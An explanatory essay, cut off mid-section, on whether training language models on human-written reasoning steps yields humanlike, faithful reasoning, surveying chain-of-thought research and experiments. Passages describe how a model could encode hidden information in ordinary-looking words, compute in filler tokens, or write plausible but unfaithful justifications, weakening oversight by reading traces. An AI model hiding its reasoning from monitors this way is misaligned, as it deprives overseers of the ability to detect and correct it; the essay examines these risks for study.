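# Whether training on human step-by-step reasoning makes a language model reason like a human

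## How language models are taught to write out their reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Some training teaches a model to imitate solutions written by people or other models, and some rewards any text that ends in a correct answer. The resulting text often reads like a person thinking aloud.

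In *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of this kind of training, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write that its ultimate goal is to make models reason like humans, and they credit recent methods with "human-like thinking abilities". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) were more careful in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote that a chain of thought emulates human thought processes, but that this leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning.

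### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. To produce one token, the network runs once over the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run, called a forward pass, turns the text into lists of numbers and puts them through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-J, an early open model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 28 layers, and each pass goes through just those 28 layers however hard the question is.

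Wei and colleagues illustrate the effect of written steps with a short word problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more; how many apples does it have? When the worked example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model answered 27. When the example included steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The longer reply meant that the network ran many more forward passes before producing its answer, and later passes could use the "3" already in the text.

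A single chain of thought, such as this one about apples, is called a trace, whether a model learns from it or produces it. A model may also compute several steps in its internal numbers without writing any of them down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

### Learning from text that people wrote

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Human writing includes some worked solutions, but not many. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that mathematics makes up only a small fraction of online text. They therefore assembled an extra pretraining collection from over 100,000 Khan Academy exercises with full solutions and about 5 million script-generated problems, some of which included steps.

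By 2022, pretraining had advanced enough that the largest models could write out their reasoning after seeing only a few examples of the format. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in front of each question, without changing the network. On a set of school word problems, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with steps than without, and Wei and colleagues describe the small models' chains of thought as fluent but illogical.

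Supervised fine-tuning goes further and adjusts the model's parameters on chosen example texts. The school word problems came from GSM8K, a dataset built for this purpose. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which has 8,500 problems of two to eight steps, each with a solution in ordinary language. The solution writers were told to explain their work as fully as they could, in their own style.

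The fine-tuning objective is the same as in pretraining. In the notation of Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, slightly simplified, the loss on one example is:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the written solution, including the final answer, and θ stands for all the network's parameters. The term p(yₜ | …) is the probability the network gives to the example's actual token at position t, given the question and the example's earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive, and Σₜ adds up the terms for all positions. Training changes θ to lower the average loss over all examples.

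Suppose the example solution includes "23 − 20 = 3". The final "3" adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The word "apples" later in the solution is counted the same way. The formula doesn't account for whether a step is correct or how the network arrives at its probabilities.

Copying steps nevertheless improved accuracy on GSM8K. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote a full solution first, and 5.2% when it had been trained to give only the answer. A calculator filled in results wherever the models marked a calculation. Results were mixed on the MATH dataset, which has 12,500 competition problems with step-by-step solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues found, also in 2021, that training on the solutions improved accuracy by 10% in relative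 terms over training on questions and answers alone, but that their models scored lower when they wrote steps before answering than when they answered immediately.

Chen and colleagues describe a variant in which the training examples put the answer before the explanation. An explanation in this format cannot help the model produce the answer, because the model writes the answer first.

### Learning from text that models wrote

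Human solutions are expensive, and in 2022 Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, in *STaR*, showed how to do with very few of them. Their procedure, which they tried on GPT-J, runs as a loop:

1. The model sees a handful of worked examples and writes a trace and an answer for every question in a dataset.
2. A filter keeps the traces whose answer matches the known one and discards the rest.
3. For questions that the model got wrong, the prompt supplies the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a trace that leads to it. The hint is then deleted, so that the training example looks as though the model had found the answer unaided.
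4. Supervised fine-tuning on the collected traces, starting again from the original model, yields a new model, and the loop repeats.

The model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% when trained on answers alone. On GSM8K, it scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8%.

The filter checks only answers, and the third step adds explanations written to fit an answer the model was given. In some runs, the model's reasoning did not support its answer. Asked where a man might be while he waits for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and concluded that the answer was therefore the train station, which was the option marked correct. Zelikman and colleagues attributed this to the hints the model had seen in training.

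STaR is a form of distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on traces that a model wrote. Usually a stronger model writes the traces and a smaller one learns from them. When a model learns from its own traces, as in STaR, Chandra and colleagues call it self-distillation. Human text still influences the smaller model indirectly, through what the stronger model learned from it.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning does away with example solutions altogether. The model writes traces for a problem, a checker compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on a program, and the training makes successful traces more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek brought the method to wide attention in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. The step from STaR is short, as Zelikman and colleagues showed with a little algebra. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,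 then the parameters should move in the direction

Σ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x)

averaged over the traces that the model writes. In this expression r̂ is a trace, ŷ the answer it ends in, y the correct answer and ∇ the direction of change in the parameters that raises the log-probability most steeply. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, so it deletes every failed trace, just as STaR's filter does. What remains is the fine-tuning update from above, applied to text of the model's own making.

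Both the filter and the reward check only the final answer, so a trace with flawed reasoning passes if its answer is right. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to score solutions, using only the final answers as labels, some solutions with flawed reasoning counted as correct. Zelikman and colleagues found that when they let the model sample its traces more freely, right answers with wrong reasoning became much more common, and training on them did harm. Process supervision is meant to address this by having people, or a model trained on people's judgments, assess every step. The trace "23 − 20 = 2, and 2 + 6 = 9" earns the full outcome reward because 9 is the right answer, but a judge assessing each step would reject both steps.

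Developers commonly combine these methods. According to Chen and colleagues, they first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write a chain of thought before its answer, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning.

### Four claims about a trace

Saying that a model reasons like a human can mean at least four things. The weakest is that its written reasoning reads like a person's. A stronger claim is that the reasoning is valid, meaning that it correctly derives the answer. A third is that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The fourth is algorithmic likeness, meaning that the model solves the problem by the method a person would use.

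The apple problem shows how much these can differ. The example assumes that the ordinary human method is to subtract 20 and then add 6. The cases in the table are invented.

| What the model writes | What happens in the network | Reads like a person's | Valid | Faithful | Person's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9." | It retrieves 9 from an identical problem in its training data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
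| "23 − 20 = 4, and 4 + 6 = 10." | It computes each result from the line before | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with a slip |
| "c23 u20 > 3 b6 > 9" | It computes each result from the one before | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Could it be 0? Then they began with 14, too few. Could it be 1?" and so on up to 9 | It tests each number in turn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "They are 20 − 6 = 14 apples down, and 23 − 14 = 9." | It subtracts 20, then adds 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

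Models sometimes reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led to right answers on GSM8K and found almost all of them valid, though they report two exceptions in the main text and one in the appendix. In the exception they print, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the model has to find how many remain. It worked out that each group had 12 penguins and answered 12 without subtracting. The answer was right only because the remaining third was also 12. Such luck is rare when the answer can be any number, but it is much more likely in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among five options is right a fifth of the time.

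Humanlike text is not hard to produce. When Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations, the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the STaR model's explanation to a human one. This indicates that the human explanations, which included "The only answer that makes sense", were weak, and Zelikman and colleagues did not interpret the result as human-level performance.

Algorithmic likeness is harder to judge because people solve the same problem in different ways. In one GSM8K problem, a van carries 180 bottles of three kinds, and half of each kind go to the first house. The human solution takes seven steps to work out the number of each kind, halve each number and add the results. The STaR model divided 180 by 2. A quick-witted pupil would have done the same, so a mismatch with one person's solution does not show that a method is unlike a human's. Likeness also depends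 on the level of detail being compared, since a trace may follow the human order of steps without recording how the network got from "23 − 20" to "3".

A reader can check a trace's validity from the trace alone, but checking its faithfulness requires evidence about the model, and checking algorithmic likeness requires evidence about people as well. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. It notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. Researchers have not settled on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that they cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on proxies, whose results can differ from one task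 or model to the next.

The distinction matters for safety because people would like to oversee a model by reading its reasoning. Someone who finds a plan to cheat in a trace can stop the model before it acts. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but cautioned that fully explaining the computations behind an answer was still an open question. Oversight requires legibility, meaning that a person can read and follow the trace. It also requires monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the trace to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. A legible trace can still hide what a reader most needs to know, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case. Zelikman and colleagues describe how a model could produce one by picking its answer immediately,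 on biased grounds, and then writing a justification in which no bias appears.

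## What copying written steps can teach in principle

The fine-tuning loss does not measure how a model computes its probabilities, so a low loss cannot guarantee that the model reasons as the writer did. A low loss may still make this likely, depending on how many other computations could produce the same text and how closely the text followed the writer's thinking.

### Two ways to print the same addition

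Suppose the training examples show long addition with one line per column, and the model has to add 478 and 256. The table compares two procedures that print the same three lines. The column method is the one schools teach. The total-first method computes 734 in a single forward pass before printing the first line, then prints lines that match that total.

| Printed line | Column method | Total-first method |
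|---|---|---|
| "8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1" | Adds 8 and 6 | Copies the 4 from 734. The middle digit, 3, is one more than the last digit of 7 + 5, so the carry must be 1 |
| "7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1" | Adds 7, 5 and the written carry | Copies the 3. The leading digit, 7, is one more than 4 + 2, so the carry must be 1 |
| "4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7" | Adds 4, 2 and the written carry | Copies the 7 |

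Both methods produce a valid trace, but only the column method's trace is faithful. As long as the total-first method gets its totals right, the two procedures print the same text for every sum and have the same loss. If someone changes the first line to "carry 0", the column method continues with "7 + 5 + 0 = 12", while the total-first method still prints "7 + 5 + 1 = 13". Correct training examples never contain such an error, so they do not distinguish the two procedures. Researchers have looked inside networks to study which procedure real models resemble.

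Along with the loss, a network's architecture, its pretraining and the order of its training data influence what it learns, because they make some procedures easier to reach than others. The example shows that a shortcut can fit the text perfectly, but not that training is likely to produce one.

### What harder problems can rule out

The usual reply is that shortcuts fail on harder problems. A network that adds using memorised sums and rough estimates may do well with three-digit numbers but will go wrong with forty-digit ones, whereas the column method works at any length. If a model solves sums much longer than those in its training data, it has probably learned something more general than a shortcut for short ones, but not necessarily the column method. Computer chips add long numbers by working out the carries in parallel, and a network could in principle do the same.

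Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, use sorting to illustrate how examples can fit more than one rule. If the examples show only lists without duplicates, such as [2, 1, 3], a learner cannot tell whether the rule is to sort the list, or to remove duplicates and then sort. The two rules give different results for a list with a duplicate, such as [1, 2, 2, 3], so an example of that kind shows which one is correct.

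Their main result concerns a case simple enough to solve mathematically. Each problem gives L examples, and the task is to find D weights that predict each example's result from its D input numbers. The teacher uses gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly makes a small correction:

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − (η/L) · X(Xᵀsₖ − y)

Here sₖ is the list of weights after k steps, X holds the inputs, y holds the results and η sets the size of the correction. The part in brackets is the current prediction error. A small attention network sees the examples and sₖ, and learns to produce sₖ₊₁. Its prediction has the form

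ŝₖ₊₁ = sₖ + (1/L) · X(XᵀA sₖ + ηy)

where A is a D × D table of adjustable numbers. If A has −η along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula becomes the teacher's rule exactly.

Takanami and Pehlevan ask when K steps of teaching are enough for the network to find this A and continue correctly beyond step K. The answer rests mainly on counting equations. A contains D² unknown numbers. Each teacher step gives D equations, except the first, which starts from zero weights and so does not involve A. With M problems, the equations outnumber the unknowns when M(K − 1) > D. For D = 100, that takes 101 problems of two steps each, or 11 problems of 11 steps. This holds when L, the number of examples per problem, is larger than D. With fewer examples, each problem reveals only part of the rule, and the requirement rises to M(K − 1) > D²/L.

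Above the threshold, the network keeps following the teacher's rule on runs longer than those it was trained on. Below it, the error in a long run may stay bounded, build up steadily or grow exponentially. When each problem has few examples, more teaching can make long runs worse before it makes them better. Takanami and Pehlevan found similar patterns in simulations with less restricted networks, including one with two standard attention heads.

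In this setting, written steps can be enough to determine the rule that produced them, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions. The steps are lists of numbers from one exact rule, and the derivation takes D, L and M to infinity together. The network has a single layer and is designed to build each step from the one before, so it cannot use anything like the total-first method. People's solutions skip steps, mix methods and contain slips, so no single rule generates them. The lesson most likely to carry over is that varied steps constrain a learner more than many similar ones.

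### Why long computations must pass through the text

Another argument comes from the design of the network. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer can look up internal numbers from earlier positions in the text, but only those from the layer below. Information therefore moves up through the layers, and a result at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. A computation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform has to use the text.

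The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, a model can write the parity so far after each bit, giving 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 is the answer. Each new token depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so even a shallow network can continue for a million bits.

Parity, the task of checking whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, is easy to explain, but it doesn't prove that a transformer needs written steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute parity for arbitrarily long strings in one pass if its numbers have a fixed precision, but it can if the precision may grow slowly with the length of the string. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so the network can count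 all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd.

A better example is a row of five cups and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The order of the instructions matters, and nobody knows a shortcut like counting for five cups. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth cannot track arbitrarily long lists in one pass, even with the higher numerical precision. It can track them if it writes down the arrangement after each instruction. In their experiments, small transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions.

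Written steps also give a learner more information, which might explain the improvement instead of depth. Li and colleagues tested this by training some networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without feeding those predictions back in as text. Only the networks that generated the arrangements as text and then received them as input solved the task well.

The proof also shows how much writing out steps can add. Any step-by-step computation can be expressed as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. The transformer carries out one operation per token and writes down the result, which resets its "depth" to 0, as Li and colleagues put it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on the number of steps. The gain is small if that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but if it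 grows in proportion to the length, the model can handle tasks such as the cups. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written steps can compute anything a computer can.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but real problems are finite. In one pass, a network can combine neighbouring instructions for the cups in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so each doubling of the list needs only a few more layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that actual models can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the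 text adds only 8 operations to the smallest model's bound.

This argument applies to long computations, so it doesn't imply that a model must write down the two steps of the apple problem. It covers fewer computations as networks become deeper, but so far depth has grown slowly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports this for openly available models, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

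Written steps also make some computations easier to learn, even when a network could perform them without steps. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that had to find the parity of certain bits in a string. Any gradient-based training method needs a great many updates without supervision of the intermediate values, but one update is enough when the correct intermediate parities are used as training targets. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the comparison to the parity of the whole string and also finds a much better guarantee with written steps.

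### Why the words need not keep their meaning

A model that has to pass information through its text does not need to write it in plain English. In the parity example, it could write "moss" for 0 and "lamp" for 1, and every theorem would still hold. It could even write a fluent essay on another subject, using "so" for 0 and "thus" for 1. A reader would see ordinary prose, but the model could read the running parity from those two words. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry more than 15 bits, which is enough to encode the arrangement of five cups, since that takes fewer than 7.

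Tokens can also help without carrying any message, because each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained transformers that solved certain tasks perfectly when a row of dots preceded the answer, but did poorly when they had to answer immediately. A fixed row of dots cannot pass results back to the bottom layer, so it does not help with long serial computations. Dots made no difference to the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that much larger models use such filler. In one case, the intermediate values 77 and 35 and their sum, 112, could be read from the internal numbers at the filler positions.

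Pretraining gives a reason to expect the words in a model's written steps to have their ordinary meanings. In human text, "3" nearly always means three, so a network predicts the text better if it treats "3" that way. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already does this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this tendency a "natural language prior" and expect it to weaken when training adds other incentives, such as a reward for solving hard problems. Sheffield and colleagues turned the idea into conditions that a developer can check before training. The network must start from pretraining on material that people can understand. It must keep using the tokens from that pretraining, and no later change may turn them into a code for something else, such as the network's own internal numbers. These conditions don't limit ordinary reinforcement learning, so a model can meet them all and still write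 traces that nobody can follow.

The serial-depth argument therefore strongly supports the claim that some tokens affect the answer. Whether those tokens mean what they appear to mean depends on a habit the model learned in pretraining, and how well that habit survives later training has to be tested.

### Written steps as reports of human thought

The example solutions are a person's reports of their method, though so far they have stood in for the method itself. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such reports.

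In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not know what caused their own judgments. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour usually offer a plausible theory of it, much as an observer would. These theories are sometimes right, but people cannot tell whether they are by looking inward.

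Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that it matters a great deal how people are asked. People who think aloud during a task voice whatever has their attention, which changes their thinking little. Explaining a choice afterwards requires memory and inference, and much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from such explanations. Ericsson and Simon accepted that thinking aloud is incomplete, because practised steps happen too automatically to leave anything to report.

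Most human solutions in training data are closer to explanation than to thinking aloud. The people who wrote the GSM8K solutions presumably knew how to solve each problem before they explained their work. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson for the point that explanations after the fact serve to teach or convince, and may reveal little about the thinking behind them. A published proof, for example, rarely includes the failed attempts.

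Someone who adds long numbers on paper uses the written carry to reach the answer, so the written steps record part of the process itself. They do not show how the person got from "8 + 6" to "14". Most adults simply remember that sum and could not explain it further, so there are no written steps for a model to copy. Much human text leaves out the steps altogether. To predict an answer key, for example, a network must get from question to answer in one pass, using whatever method it has learned.

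Even a model that perfectly learned the process behind its training text would have learned how people write up solutions, which is a related but different skill from finding them.

### Two views of imitated reasoning

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what to call the result. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. People learn many ways of reasoning by imitation, and often use rules of thumb without understanding the principles behind them. A model that finds and corrects a mistake in a step it wrote has gained information from its own words. Kempt and Lavie therefore want to drop the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine phrases without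 understanding them.

They call simulated reasoning only a subset of what people do. They think it differs fundamentally from human reasoning because it lacks common sense and experience of the world, and they expect this to make it brittle. They propose asking whether a model's reasoning is at a human level rather than whether it is humanlike. They find it implausible in many cases that a trace describes a matching process inside the model, but they leave the question open.

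Whether a model is reasoning depends largely on how the word is defined. The total-first method solves sums, so it may well count as reasoning by the behavioural standard, even though its written lines contribute nothing. Kempt and Lavie make a reasonable case for using the word. Whether the trace is faithful and whether the model uses a person's method are separate questions.

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's trace, the tokens it produces before an answer, "thoughts." They argue that these tokens need not mean anything to a reader and that the term misleads users and researchers. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more probable. A useful addition need not be readable, since nonsense strings can sometimes get a model past its safety training. Their evidence includes experiments in which models trained on steps from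 unrelated problems still solved mazes. They also cite a study by members of their group in which people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept wrong answers. They think trust should depend on checking the solution itself.

Two arguments by Kambhampati and colleagues go further than the theory allows. DeepSeek had highlighted a moment when its model wrote "aha", as if it had suddenly understood something. They object that the input to the next forward pass differs only by that one token. That is true, but in the parity example a single token holds everything the model needs to continue. Whether "aha" plays a comparable role has to be tested. They also write that no theory causally connects the meaning of the steps to the solution. Kim and Suzuki's analysis is a small counterexample, in which the model learns quickly because the intermediate parities are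 correct.

The two papers differ little on how humanlike the models' reasoning is. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the steps lead logically to the answer. They say their main argument is not about whether the tokens show humanlike reasoning, which they consider hard to define. Kempt and Lavie assume that models use the content of what they write, but Kambhampati and colleagues doubt it. Experiments that alter the steps can help show which view is right.

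### The early case for supervising the process

Some safety researchers saw written steps as a way to avoid the risks of training on results alone. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research non-profit Ought argued for process-based systems, which consist of steps that people understand and supervise directly.

People who favoured training on reasoning steps rather than outcomes had two main reasons. First, for many important questions, such as whether a policy will work over twenty years, the outcome arrives too late to train on, but people can judge the reasoning today. Second, they thought it was safer. Strongly optimising a system for a measured result rewards it for gaming the measure, and people may not notice once the system is more capable than they are. If each step has to be sound on its own merits, the system gains nothing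 from a step that only helps it score well.

This runs into the problem from the addition example when it is applied to a single model's chain of thought. A judge who reads the three lines will approve all of them, whichever method the model used. Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind a stricter arrangement that splits the system into small tasks. Suppose one call to the model receives only the digits 8 and 6, and the next receives only 7, 5 and the carry. No call receives both full numbers, so none can work out the total in advance, and the first call can pass information to the second only through the written carry. The written steps in such a system are faithful by construction, at least down to the level of a single call.

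Training on written steps requires someone who knows how to divide up the problem. People can do that for addition, but they cannot yet write down the steps for many of the tasks developers care about most. A system restricted to steps that people can specify and judge may also do worse than one free to find its own, which gives developers a reason to return to training on outcomes.

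## Training on steps written by people compared with steps written by models

Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the solutions, so researchers can train the same model on the same problems and change only who wrote the steps. In most of these experiments, the model learned more from steps written by another model than from steps written by people.

### Fifty problems, solved by people and by a model

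Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, recruited volunteers who had once competed in mathematics contests and were now students, professors and engineers. They wrote solutions to 50 problems, mostly at the level of American high-school competitions. One problem asks for all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The solutions went through four versions, which Du and colleagues released as the Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning dataset:

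1. The volunteers documented their thinking in great detail, often in more depth than a textbook. Their instructions told them not to imitate the style of reasoning models.
2. They divided each solution into phases, with headings such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach" and "But wait...", which marked a mistake or an obstacle.
3. They added a section that tried simple special cases first, as a teacher might suggest to a pupil.
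4. They rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them.

For comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 512 solutions to each problem, and Du and colleagues kept one with the right answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on each set of solutions. This model is from the same family but had not yet learned to write long reasoning. They tested the resulting models on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average accuracy over 64 attempts at each problem, and the accuracy when the most common of the 64 answers counts as the model's answer.

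| Training text | Examples | Average length in tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| None, but 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |

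After training on the human solutions, the model was about as accurate as it had been with no training and only examples in its prompt. The results for the human solutions look somewhat better with voting. The model trained on version 1 of these solutions scored 15.2% by vote, close to the 16.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model that does not write long reasoning. The trained model could evidently reach a fair number of right answers, but not reliably.

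The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's, so length explains little of the gap. Phrases such as "but wait", which people often associate with reasoning models, also explain little of it. Adding them in version 2 did not help, and when Du and colleagues deleted the ten most common ones from the QwQ traces, accuracy only fell to 18.7%. They also asked an ordinary Qwen model to add self-checks to solutions it had written earlier. Training on almost 5,000 of these edited solutions gave an accuracy of at most 12.4%.

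Training on just 20 QwQ traces raised the student's accuracy to 17.1%. Du and colleagues argue that so few examples cannot convey much new knowledge, so the model must have shifted to a more exploratory way of solving problems. This is a reasonable interpretation of the text the model writes. However, they define "reasoning mode" as clearly outperforming a much larger ordinary model on hard problems, so their test measures only the accuracy of the answers and can't show how the network found them.

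### Differences other than the author

Du and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best for the QwQ traces and then used them for every dataset. The learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, mattered a great deal. Training on the same 50 QwQ traces gave only 6.5% when the rate was ten times higher and 8.5% when it was ten times lower. The human solutions might have done better with settings chosen for them.

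The result also rests on 50 problems and one student model. Du and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the QwQ traces, and neither improved in the same way. QwQ and the 32-billion-parameter student belong to the same model family, so QwQ's writing may have resembled the student's own even before training.

Several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own style, while a single model wrote the QwQ traces. Du and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency made the human solutions harder to learn from. When they had a model edit version 4, accuracy rose to 7.8% with one set of instructions and 10.0% with another. They attribute the gains to a more uniform structure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these 50 human solutions were poor training text under these conditions, but weak evidence about human reasoning in general.

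### Solutions written after the problem was solved

Du and colleagues also noticed that people and models often ordered their solutions differently. A model might derive that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually solved the problem informally before writing it up, and often gave the conclusion before the steps that supported it, so the written solution didn't show how they had found the answer.

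Version 4 was meant to correct this, but it did not improve accuracy. It was still a reconstruction, not a record of someone thinking aloud. It is still unknown whether a model would learn more from transcripts of people working on a problem they had not yet solved.

An experiment with models suggests that the training text changes when its writer knows the answer in advance. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared student models trained on traces whose writer had seen the answer with student models trained on traces whose writer had not. The first kind of student stated its answer early more often, even though it had not seen the answers to the test problems. The difference was 9.4 percentage points on 387 problems that both students and the original model solved.

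This happens because a writer who knows the answer doesn't need to search for it, so the trace leads smoothly to the result. A student model trained on such traces learns to write the same way, even though it isn't given the answer at test time. If it states an answer early anyway, the later steps can't help it reach that answer. Training on tidy human solutions could therefore make a model's traces less faithful as well as less useful, although this experiment used only text written by models.

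### A larger comparison

Chandra and colleagues compared the two kinds of text on a larger scale, with several students. They used the 7,500 human solutions to competition problems in the MATH dataset, along with traces written by Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, about 6,000 with right final answers and about 6,000 with wrong ones. They also asked Gemma to paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. The table shows the best accuracy each student reached. Its second column gives the student's score without training, using the better of its results with no examples in the prompt and with four.

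| Student | No training | Human solutions | Gemma traces, right answers | Gemma traces, wrong answers | Paraphrased human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 56% | 52% | 53% | – |

For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, training on thousands of human solutions worked no better than putting four examples in the prompt. Llama also reached 23% after training on traces with right answers that it had written itself. Llama and Gemma come from different developers, so similarity between teacher and student cannot fully explain the advantage of model-written traces. The advantage was larger on GSM8K's school word problems, where Chandra and colleagues used 594 examples of each kind. Llama scored 39% after training on human solutions and 58% after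 training on Gemma's traces with right answers.

The result for Gemma-2-2B on MATH is robust. Its scores over five runs averaged 16.2% with human solutions and 22.3% with right-answer traces, and varied by only about half a point. The evidence for Llama on MATH is weaker, because its scores across runs averaged 17% with human solutions, 18% with Gemma's right-answer traces and 15% with Gemma's wrong-answer traces. Of the options in the table, Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with human solutions. Chandra and colleagues think Qwen had little left to learn from these problems. It did benefit from model-written text in a programming test.

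Traces with wrong answers can contain largely sound reasoning, which may help explain why training on them succeeds. One problem is to count the programmes of four courses that a student can choose from six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. One trace reached the right answer, 9, by luck, after counting the same case three times and adding 3 + 3 + 3. Another divided the problem into the correct three cases but got the wrong answer because it miscounted two of them. Chandra and colleagues examined ten Gemma traces of each kind and found that four of those with right answers were flawed, while six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems.

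### Closeness to the model's own distribution

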